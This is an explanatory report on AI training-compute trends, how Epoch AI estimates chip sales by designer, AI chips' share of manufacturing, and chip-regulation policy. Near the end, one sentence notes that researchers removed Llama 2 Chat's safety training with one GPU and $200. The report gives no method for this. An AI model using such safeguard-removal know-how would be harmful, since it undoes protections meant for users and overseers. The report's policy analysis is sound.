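The figures for Grok 4 don't quite fit together. H100s running at their peak 16-bit speed for 246 million chip-hours would have performed about 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ implies 57% utilisation, above the usual 30–50% for large runs. xAI may have done some of the training with 8-bit numbers, or one of the estimates may be somewhat off.

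Grok 4, released in July 2025, was in line with the trend. Growth of four to five times a year since GPT-3 would put the largest training run to date at between 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that month. The same calculation for December 2026 gives between 2.5 × 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, or five to twenty times the compute used for Grok 4. No model has a public estimate that high, so either growth has slowed or developers have not disclosed their largest runs.

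A shortage of hardware would not explain a slowdown. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about 13 days.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the large AI companies also put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods. It adds that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite having more pre-training data than any earlier model.

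### How secrecy weakens the recent end of the trend

Researchers have good training compute figures for few recent models. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision and gave no number for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores doesn't fill this gap. When Epoch AI tested that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models because they work through a problem at length before answering, and that extra computation raises their scores.

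Anthropic provided rare direct evidence on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and acknowledged that disclosure would hurt the company competitively.

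On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit of 10²⁶ includes training after pre-training. In reply, Vladimir Nesov halved an earlier guess about the compute used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov also noted that the word "most" allows that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

They may well have. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, and judges this to be roughly on Epoch AI's trend. But Greenblatt inferred the figure from Anthropic's overall compute supply, and McCandlish's statement is some reason to think such outside guesses run high.

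Secrecy could bias the trend in either direction. If developers hide their largest runs, the fitted line will be too flat, and if outsiders overestimate the runs they cannot see, it will be too steep. Suppose compute grew fourfold a year for six years, but researchers overestimated the latest models' compute by a factor of four. A line drawn between the first and last models would show fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI's fit would move less, because it uses all the models in between, many of which have better data. The average growth rate since 2020 is therefore much more certain than the rate over the past year or two.

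## How are the world's AI chips counted?

Chip companies report their revenue every quarter, but they seldom say how many AI chips they sold. Outsiders have to infer the number, mostly by dividing revenue by an estimated price. The sales database described earlier covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the calculation for each.

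### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells the most AI chips and also publishes the most about them. Its data-centre division took in $115.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That includes networking equipment, the cables and switches that connect chips. Nvidia reports networking revenue separately, and subtracting it leaves $102.3 billion of "compute" revenue. A little of this comes from software and cloud services, so the model counts 95–99% of it as hardware sales.

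The next step is to split the hardware revenue among generations of chips. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives give clues when they discuss each quarter's results. For the quarter ending in January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation that followed Hopper (the H100 and H200). In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. The model has separate shares for the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, such as the H20.

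Dividing each chip's revenue by its average price gives the number sold. Epoch AI collects prices from press reports and analysts and turns them into ranges. For the B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip, the range is $33,000 to $42,000. Taking $37,000,

$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips.

Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match the calendar, so the database divides each quarter's sales as if they were spread evenly. About 70% of this quarter fell in 2024, which puts roughly 210,000 B200s in that year. The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's table lists 201,000 for the last three months of 2024.

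Prices are the weakest input. Reported prices for an H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include part of the server's cost. In one cost breakdown, a complete server with eight H100s sold for 38% more than the chips alone. Nvidia sells some complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro seem to assemble most servers. The model uses wider price ranges to account for this.

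Analysts can also estimate a chip's price from its production cost. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If Nvidia keeps 75–80% of the selling price as gross margin (what remains after production costs), the chip sells for about $26,000 to $32,000. Epoch AI trusts this method less, because Nvidia doesn't disclose its margin on individual chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

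### Two checks against Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025, Huang disclosed that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China through October for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's reported revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would mean 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. At about $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million. The published model uses prices close to $30,000 and estimates 4.3 million chips.

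Both of Huang's numbers look rounded, which could explain part of the $26 billion gap. Server sales could explain another part. The model also leaves out the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, so it counts any L40 revenue as Hopper revenue. But one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2–3 billion for 2023, so this probably explains a small part of the gap.

The close match between the model's count of Hopper chips and Nvidia's is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is partly the result of Epoch AI adjusting the model to fit. Epoch's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the group fixed a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. The corrected model estimated more Hopper chips than Nvidia said it had sold, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly, which returned the total almost to its earlier level.

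The model does worse on Blackwell, which is a better test. It estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15% below Nvidia's own figure of 3 million. (Huang's slide showed 6 million, but he was counting each chip's two pieces of silicon as separate GPUs.) Rounding can't explain the difference, since 2.54 million chips would contain only about 5.1 million pieces, not 6 million.

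One possibility is that the assumed prices are too high. At the database's typical prices of $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for its successor, the B300, the 2.54 million chips would have brought in about $100 billion. Spread over 3 million chips, that is $33,000 each, which is at the bottom of the range for the B200 and below the range for the B300. Nvidia sells cheaper versions, so the true average price could be somewhat lower than assumed.

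The model may also attribute some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would help explain both mismatches. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, however, because closing the Blackwell gap would take about $18 billion, roughly as much as the model assigns to Hopper for all of January to October 2025. Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips then and reported that sales rose in one quarter. Epoch AI leaves the difference unresolved.

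The discrepancy is tolerable for the world total, because another 460,000 B200s would add about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the stock at the end of 2025.

### The other chip makers

The count of Nvidia's chips has been checked more than any other company's. On current evidence, Cambricon's count is probably the next most reliable, followed by those for Amazon, Google, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's database page ranks Amazon's last because it relies on indirect evidence, but Epoch AI has since replaced the method that did so.

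**Cambricon** publishes the number of chips it sells. Its 2025 annual report lists 117,436 across all products. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips for devices outside data centres, inferring that number from the revenue those chips brought in. This leaves about 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip.

The 2024 figure is less certain. Growth rates in the same report imply that Cambricon made about 25,000 chips that year and sold about 39,000. The model treats the 25,000 as Siyuan 590s and the other 14,000 as small chips. But both totals cover all products, so the other 14,000 may be chips the company had made earlier. Other evidence supports the estimate. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or 80% of 25,000, and is widely thought to be the customer that provided 79% of Cambricon's revenue.

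**Amazon** designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres, so there are no outside sales to count. Epoch AI's initial estimate started with two large sites built for the AI developer Anthropic. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimated that they held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then guessed that these sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a total of about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

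The database originally used an even higher figure, 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. In March, Epoch replaced its estimate, which had been about 1.8 times too high, with Amazon's number. Epoch's methodology omits the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence. The number of older Amazon chips is also very uncertain, between 200,000 and 1 million for 2024, but each is only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2.

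**Google** designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which has them manufactured and sells them to Google. The model estimates how much Google pays Broadcom in total and divides that by an estimated price per chip.

Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that custom AI chips made up roughly 65–70% of that, which comes to $8–8.5 billion. The main customers were Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose its spending with Broadcom, about $1 billion, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. That leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. The estimate for 2025 is about $12 billion.

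TPUs have no published price, so Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make. It adds up the costs of the processor, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging, and the circuit board, power parts and testing. For the TPUv7 this comes to $4,600–5,500. If Broadcom's gross margin is 60%, production costs are the other 40% of the price, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for

$5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = $12,500.

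The margin is plausibly between 50% and 65%, which implies a price between $10,000 and about $14,300. To combine this uncertainty with that of the other inputs, the model runs the calculation many times, each time drawing every input at random from its range. It reports the median result and the range of the middle 90%. Its median price for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

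The mix of TPU versions also affects estimates of total computing power, since a TPUv7 is more than ten times as fast as a v5e. In January 2026, after consulting experts, Epoch revised its estimates of when Google moved from one version to the next and of Broadcom's margins. According to its changelog, this raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their total computing power by 36%.

**AMD** said that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters it reports their revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. In the model, Instinct's estimated share of data-centre revenue in 2025 ranges from 25% to 53%, depending on the quarter. The split of sales among chips that cost between $10,000 and $30,000 is also a guess.

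Estimates for **Huawei** depend entirely on outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips and the broker Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. The Commerce figure may cover only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei had also been using parts from abroad. Epoch AI chose about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail.

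It converts these to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow. Even if every chip in the Commerce Department's count were the faster of Huawei's two main models, the total would be only about 154,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cautions in its table notes that the ranges for Huawei's chip numbers shouldn't be taken too literally.

The database leaves out several other designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks their chips provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, based partly on how much memory and advanced packaging the industry uses. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

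### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

H100-equivalents compare chips by peak 8-bit speed alone. These are the conversion rates implied by Epoch AI's table and, for Cambricon, its methodology:

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 |
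| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.3 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2.5 |

The conversion doesn't account for differences in memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, but both count as one H100. Similarly, the B300 counts the same as the B200 despite having about 100 gigabytes more. Memory matters a great deal for inference because the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights as it generates an answer, and this often takes longer than the calculations. According to Epoch AI, the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

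In November 2026, Epoch introduced an index for inference that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times, while its 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6 times. Tracking only H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

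Even a perfect index of chips would miss gains from arranging the same chips differently. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of an Nvidia system that splits inference between two groups of chips, one for the stage that needs the most memory and the other for the stage that needs the most arithmetic. This specialisation lets the system do more work at the same peak speed.

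Comparing 16-bit speeds instead would give nearly the same ratios for most chips, but not for Cambricon's Siyuan 590. It equals 0.26 H100s by its reported 8-bit speed and about 0.35 by its reported 16-bit speed. Some of that difference may come from unreliable specifications, since the reports come from different sources.

### The size of the installed stock

The January 2026 figure of more than 15 million H100-equivalents excluded Nvidia's sales after October 2025. Epoch AI puts the total through the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million B200s and 1.5 million B300s in Nvidia's combined GB200 and GB300 systems at the end of that year, and estimates that these chips, Nvidia's newest, supplied roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

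Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. Tripling to 20 million means it started the year at a little under 7 million, and chips sold that year added about 13 million.

These totals count chips that are ready for installation, so some may not yet be in a data centre. They also include every chip sold since the records begin, even those since discarded. Discarded chips can't make up much of the total, though. In the January 2026 table, all chips sold before 2024 add up to only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and removing them all would reduce the stock at the end of 2025 by about 8%.

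Most estimates for individual chips have 90% intervals from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. Errors for different chips partly cancel in the world total, so it should be proportionally more accurate. But the intervals cover only the uncertainties that the estimators thought to include, and the Trainium2 estimate was wrong by more than a factor of 1.5.

### Is the growth rate 3.3 or 2.5?

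In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, gave a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Over three years, sales would grow 36-fold at the first rate and 16-fold at the second.

The January and October figures both measure sales. Epoch described the January result as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend line to the computing power sold each quarter.

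The rates differ mainly because they start in different years. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A trend line includes that surge if it starts in 2022 but not if it starts in 2024. The January data already showed growth slowing. For Nvidia and Google, the two companies with records from 2022, the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2023 was 5.9 times as much as a year earlier. In the last quarter of 2024, it was 2.9 times as much as a year earlier.

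The January rate also makes growth look faster because records for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their chips appear in the data all at once. Epoch AI considered this effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. In its own table, however, they supplied 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter. Much of this was Amazon's, and Epoch later cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip, but AMD and Huawei alone supplied 11%. The October rate avoids the problem because it starts when the records for these companies do.

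An older Epoch AI estimate of growth is lower than either, at 2.3 times a year since 2019, but it covered only the installed stock of Nvidia chips and included several years before the boom.

If sales grew at a constant rate for long enough, the stock would grow at the same rate. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth takes time to slow too, because the chips sold recently still outnumber everything sold before. The stock could therefore triple in 2025 even though additions were only 2.7 times those of 2024. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add about 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the stock to a little over 50 million by year-end.

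2.5 is the better figure for describing recent growth. It may already be slightly out of date, since Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024. The evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for the next generation of chips. Nvidia had started shipping that generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of its July quarter.

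## What share of all chips are high-end AI data-centre chips?

About one in every 50,000 chips sold in 2026 is a high-end AI data-centre chip, but these chips bring in roughly half of the chip industry's revenue and take up most of the world's capacity to make a few specialised components. Their share therefore depends on whether one counts chips, revenue or manufacturing capacity. In the table, the 2022 estimates come from Sastry and colleagues, the 2025 estimates from Epoch AI, and the 2026 estimates from the consulting firm Deloitte, with one correction.

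| AI chips as a share of | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, by number | 2022 | 0.00026% |
| Chips made at 7 nanometres or below, by number | 2022 | Under 1% |
| All chips, by number | 2026 | 0.002% |
| All chip revenue | 2026 | About half |
| Logic wafers made at 3–5 nanometres | 2025 | 10–12% |
| Advanced packaging capacity | 2025 | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory, by value | 2025 | About 90% |

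The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology. A smaller number means that more transistors fit into the same area.

### By number of chips

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of the co-authors of Sastry and colleagues, made the 2022 estimates and set out their method in a separate post, *What Share of All Chips Are High-End Data Center AI Chips?* (2024). Each share is a count of AI chips divided by a larger count of chips, so one can work backwards from the result. The industry sells about a trillion chips a year, and 0.00026% of a trillion is

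10¹² × 0.0000026 = 2.6 million AI chips.

If those made up less than 1% of the chips produced at 7 nanometres or below, the total must have been more than 260 million. Phones alone use hundreds of millions of such chips a year, so the share was probably well under 1%.

The 2.6 million is probably an upper limit too. The leading AI chip of 2022 was Nvidia's A100, which has about a third of the computing power of an H100. If all 2.6 million had been A100s, they would have equalled about 830,000 H100s, or half of everything in Epoch AI's sales records for 2022 and 2023 combined. That is hard to square with the boom of 2023, when quarterly sales grew sixfold. Either the estimate includes many weaker chips or it is too high. (The paper also rounds 0.00026% to "less than 1 in 400,000", though it is closer to 1 in 385,000.)

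For 2026, Deloitte starts from a leading AI chip maker that has secured about 800,000 wafers for its main chip. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. Deloitte assumes 20 finished chips per wafer and gives the company 80% of the market:

800,000 × 20 = 16 million chips

16 million ÷ 0.80 = 20 million AI chips worldwide.

It puts sales of all chips in 2025 at 1.05 trillion. The share is therefore

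20 million ÷ 1.05 trillion ≈ 0.000019, or about 0.002%.

Deloitte gives this share as 0.2%, which is a hundred times too high. That would mean 2.1 billion AI chips, about one for every four people on Earth.

The count of 20 million is rough. If all those chips were as fast as an Nvidia B200, they would add 50 million H100-equivalents in a year, but the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year implies about 33 million. That would be about 13 million chips at B200 speeds, or 0.0013% of all chips. AI chips are a tiny fraction of the total by either count.

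The share depends more on which chips count as AI chips. An AI server rack contains over 4,500 packaged chips, according to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication. Most are cheap supporting parts such as power controllers and sensors, and EMSNow's *Powering AI* puts these parts at roughly 10% of the value of the chips in a server. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 GPUs, so each GPU comes with about 60 other chips. Counting all of them as AI chips would raise the 2026 share to about 0.12%.

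AI chips have certainly become more common, but the 2022 and 2026 estimates use different definitions and methods, so the sevenfold difference between them is not a reliable measure of the increase.

### By revenue

Deloitte expects AI chips to bring in about $500 billion of the chip industry's $975 billion revenue in 2026. Divided among 20 million chips, that is $25,000 each. The remaining $475 billion, spread over a trillion other chips, comes to about 45 cents each.

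The estimate of one half may be too high. Deloitte first estimated AI chip revenue at $300 billion. In December 2025, an industry statistics body raised its forecast for all chips by $175 billion, and Deloitte attributed the whole increase to AI demand and added it to the AI total. But AI demand has also raised the price of ordinary memory, so some of the extra revenue may come from memory chips for laptops and phones. If none of the $175 billion came from AI chips, their share would be 31%.

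### By factory capacity

AI chips require three scarce inputs. Logic wafers provide the processors that do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies them with data, and advanced packaging, mostly a TSMC process called CoWoS, joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the logic wafers made at 3–5 nanometres.

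Epoch AI gets these shares by estimating how much of each input the four companies used and dividing by the world's supply. For logic wafers, it estimates supply from TSMC's revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, and Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 per wafer:

$8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 400,000 wafers.

TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, so the global figure is about 445,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped 385,000 wafers that quarter, which is close to Epoch's estimate for TSMC. In the other quarters of 2025, Epoch's estimates were 6–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

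To estimate how many wafers the four companies used, Epoch starts with the number of chips they sold. It then adds chips that they had made but not yet sold, including 600,000–700,000 of Nvidia's H20s that new US export rules left stranded in April 2025. The formula is

wafers used = chips made ÷ (chips per wafer × share that work × share that survive packaging).

Factories make the parts of a chip weeks before the chip is sold, so Epoch AI also has to match each chip to the period when it used up capacity. The assumed gap between production and sale explains most of the difference between its published figures for logic wafers. For the 12% estimate, Epoch AI assumed a gap of 16 weeks and compared AI demand with a supply of about 3.4 million wafers. It now assumes ten weeks, which moves the comparison to a later period with a supply of about 3.8 million wafers and gives an estimate of about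 10%. AI chips used roughly 400,000 wafers in both cases.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Analysts estimate that it rose from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 a month at the end of 2025, and Epoch assumes a linear increase between those dates. In the newer model, the four companies used 87% of this capacity in 2025. Their modelled share was 99% in the first quarter, when packaging was the main limit on production, and about 85% after TSMC expanded.

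Epoch estimates the size of the world HBM market by dividing a manufacturer's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. By this method, the market roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. The four companies' share of it rose from about 66% to 90%, and reached 97% in the last quarter, partly because newer chips carry much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100.

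The four companies' shares of HBM and advanced packaging are lower than the share that goes to AI as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that manufacturers produce both almost exclusively for AI. The 66% of HBM that went to the four companies in 2024 therefore does not mean that the remaining third went to products other than AI chips. Chinese companies bought a great deal of HBM that year, especially in December, just before new US export controls took effect.

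Any errors in Epoch's count of chips sold carry over into these estimates. For Nvidia's Blackwell generation, that count was about 15% below Nvidia's own figure, and a similar undercount here could explain part of the packaging capacity that appears unused. Outside estimates give some reassurance, as the research firm TrendForce's figures for the four companies add up to 95% of the HBM market in 2025, a little above Epoch's 90%.

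The 3–5 nanometre range also excludes SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese chip supplier, whose most advanced factories work at around 7 nanometres. In a scenario from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 of the roughly 45,000 advanced wafers SMIC can make each month, or about 44%. AI may therefore take a much larger share of advanced manufacturing in China than it does worldwide.

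### Why so few chips use so many wafers

AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips by number in 2022 and about 10% of advanced wafers in 2025. Most of that gap comes from their size. The processor dies (single pieces of silicon) in Nvidia's AI chips measure 814–850 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 70% of them work, a wafer provides enough for 21 B200s, which need two dies each. About 20 of those chips are left after losses in packaging, which matches Deloitte's assumption.

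A phone's main processor measures roughly 100 square millimetres, and about 600 fit on a wafer. Imagine ten wafers, one for AI chips and nine for phone processors. They would yield

1 × 20 = 20 AI chips and 9 × 600 = 5,400 phone processors.

AI would take 10% of the wafers and account for about 0.4% of the chips. Both shares can therefore be right, and the difference between them isn't evidence of growth. The 2022 and 2025 estimates also can't be read as a trend because the older one includes chips made at 7 nanometres, while the newer one excludes them and covers only four companies.

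Epoch AI's own series for logic wafers is a better guide to the trend. It rose from 7.1% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025, and will probably keep rising because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3-nanometre wafers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone currently uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers together.

### Which share matters for which policy

**Burden on ordinary users.** Sastry and colleagues use the 2022 estimate to argue that a rule covering 20 million chips out of a trillion would leave nearly all chips unaffected. But that ratio, 1 in 50,000, overstates the case because most of the trillion are cheap parts that nobody could train a model on. It is fairer to compare AI chips with the advanced processors in phones and computers, and AI chips number under 1% of those.

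Price also separates the two groups. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 blog post, points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a device that costs less doesn't contain one. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost over $500 million at the rental price that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024. Prices have fallen since, but training at this scale still costs far more than any individual or most universities can afford.

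For governments worried that AI is taking factory capacity from other products, the share of wafers is a much more useful measure than the number of chips. AI accounts for about 10% of advanced logic wafers, which is a significant share but far from a dominant one. Epoch AI notes that AI companies can still get more by outbidding other buyers, which would leave less for phones and computers.

Consumers are already paying more for memory because HBM competes with ordinary memory for the same manufacturers' capacity. Deloitte reports that prices of common types of computer memory roughly quadrupled between September and November 2025. One popular configuration cost $250 in October 2025, and Deloitte thought it could reach $700 by March 2026. Deloitte also expected memory prices to reduce sales of phones and personal computers in 2026. The shares in the table don't show how much of all memory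 production goes to AI, so they couldn't have been used to predict these effects.

Revenue share is the relevant measure of what restrictions would cost the industry. A rule that sharply reduced sales of AI chips would affect very few chips but could remove a large part of the industry's income. However, Deloitte expects that a fall in AI chip sales would leave few factories idle, because AI chips use so little of total manufacturing capacity.

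Packaging and HBM are the most promising places to monitor production, because almost all of their output goes into AI chips. A regulator who monitored advanced logic wafers would have to separate a small number of AI chips from a large number of phone processors. Packaging and HBM also have few suppliers, and TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, also does the packaging.

A regulator who starts monitoring late may miss existing stockpiles. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung alone shipped around 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese companies in December 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so those shipments would be enough for about 1.75 million chips, more than twice Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output in 2025.

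### Can rules leave consumer chips alone?

AI chips' small share of all chips is useful to regulators only if nobody can get the same results with ordinary chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that this separation between AI chips and ordinary chips may not last, because a determined developer might train a model on linked gaming GPUs despite the loss of performance. Epoch AI's counts of AI chips would not reveal such a project, because they leave out gaming GPUs. Monitoring HBM and advanced packaging would not reveal it either, since gaming GPUs now use neither.

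IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from before the release of GPT-5, examined this possibility for China. It found news reports of Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards for AI work. In its simulation, a determined buyer could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, by 2035. Better enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds.

Cost would not prevent developers from training large models on gaming cards. High-end gaming cards sell for less than a tenth of the price of data-centre GPUs, and IAPS estimates that they train large models about a third as fast, so they provide more training speed for the money. But they don't fit standard servers, and Nvidia's software licence forbids their use in data centres. IAPS thinks a large engineering effort could overcome such problems.

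A million gaming cards, each a third as fast as an H100, would have the computing power of about 330,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation, they could repeat the training of GPT-4 in a little over two days and that of Grok 4, the largest publicly known run, in about two months. This supports IAPS's conclusion that a stockpile could produce significant AI systems, but it would still fall behind the frontier. The largest known AI data centre already has more than four times as much computing power as the stockpile would, and IAPS expects data-centre GPUs to go from three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 to five times as fast in 2035. It also estimates that the stockpile would have at most a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips China makes for itself.

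Such a cluster would be hard to hide. A high-end gaming card draws about 450 watts, so a million of them would need 450 megawatts, not counting cooling. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts for its 200,000 AI chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

This suggests that regulators can regulate a building full of gaming cards without regulating the ones in people's homes. The revoked 2023 US executive order took roughly this approach. Its reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second applied only to a single data centre whose chips had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold, and so would about 300,000 gaming cards that were each a third as fast. But a developer could have avoided the rule by using slower connections or spreading the cards over several sites.

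Training a model on machines in many places requires sending large amounts of data between them, and consumer internet connections are slow. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called massively decentralised training technically infeasible. Developers have since made some progress, but Astral Codex Ten estimates that the largest successful decentralised run was about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. If frontier scale means Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the decentralised run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 in 2020.

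Phones and laptops are even less suitable for training a frontier model. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario that recommends a US–Chinese agreement to control AI chips, estimates that training one on them would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could use that many devices in secret.

AI chips that regulators fail to find are a more realistic concern. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. The world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost as much computing power as the million gaming cards, and the chips would be far easier to link together.

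The exemption for consumer devices could become harder to defend if their production grew quickly. The AI Futures Project suggests that, if output were on course to double, governments might have to cap it or require designs that cannot train AI. At current growth rates, output would double in the mid-2030s. Chip companies already have some reason to keep the consumer and data-centre markets apart, because they earn more from data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia has deliberately limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. IAPS warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only GPUs that American companies could sell in China. It recommends that US regulators keep exempting consumer GPUs for now, but refuse the exemption to any future consumer GPU that is well suited to large AI workloads.

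Leaving consumer chips unregulated carries some risks even if no one links them together. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Meta had already done the expensive training and published the weights, so a limit on large clusters would not have stopped the researchers.

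## Who owns the chips, and how many serve the frontier laboratories?

Five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, so chip ownership is a poor guide to who is building frontier models.

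### From sales to owners

Epoch AI starts with its counts of chips sold and divides each designer's chips among the buyers. It assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells to them through server makers.

Nvidia does disclose what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, usually about half. To divide that share among individual companies, Epoch AI relies on analysts. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that the hyperscalers bought nothing else from the company. Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was then

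19% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 22%.

Epoch AI uses 21%, after averaging in a slightly lower estimate from the research firm Omdia.

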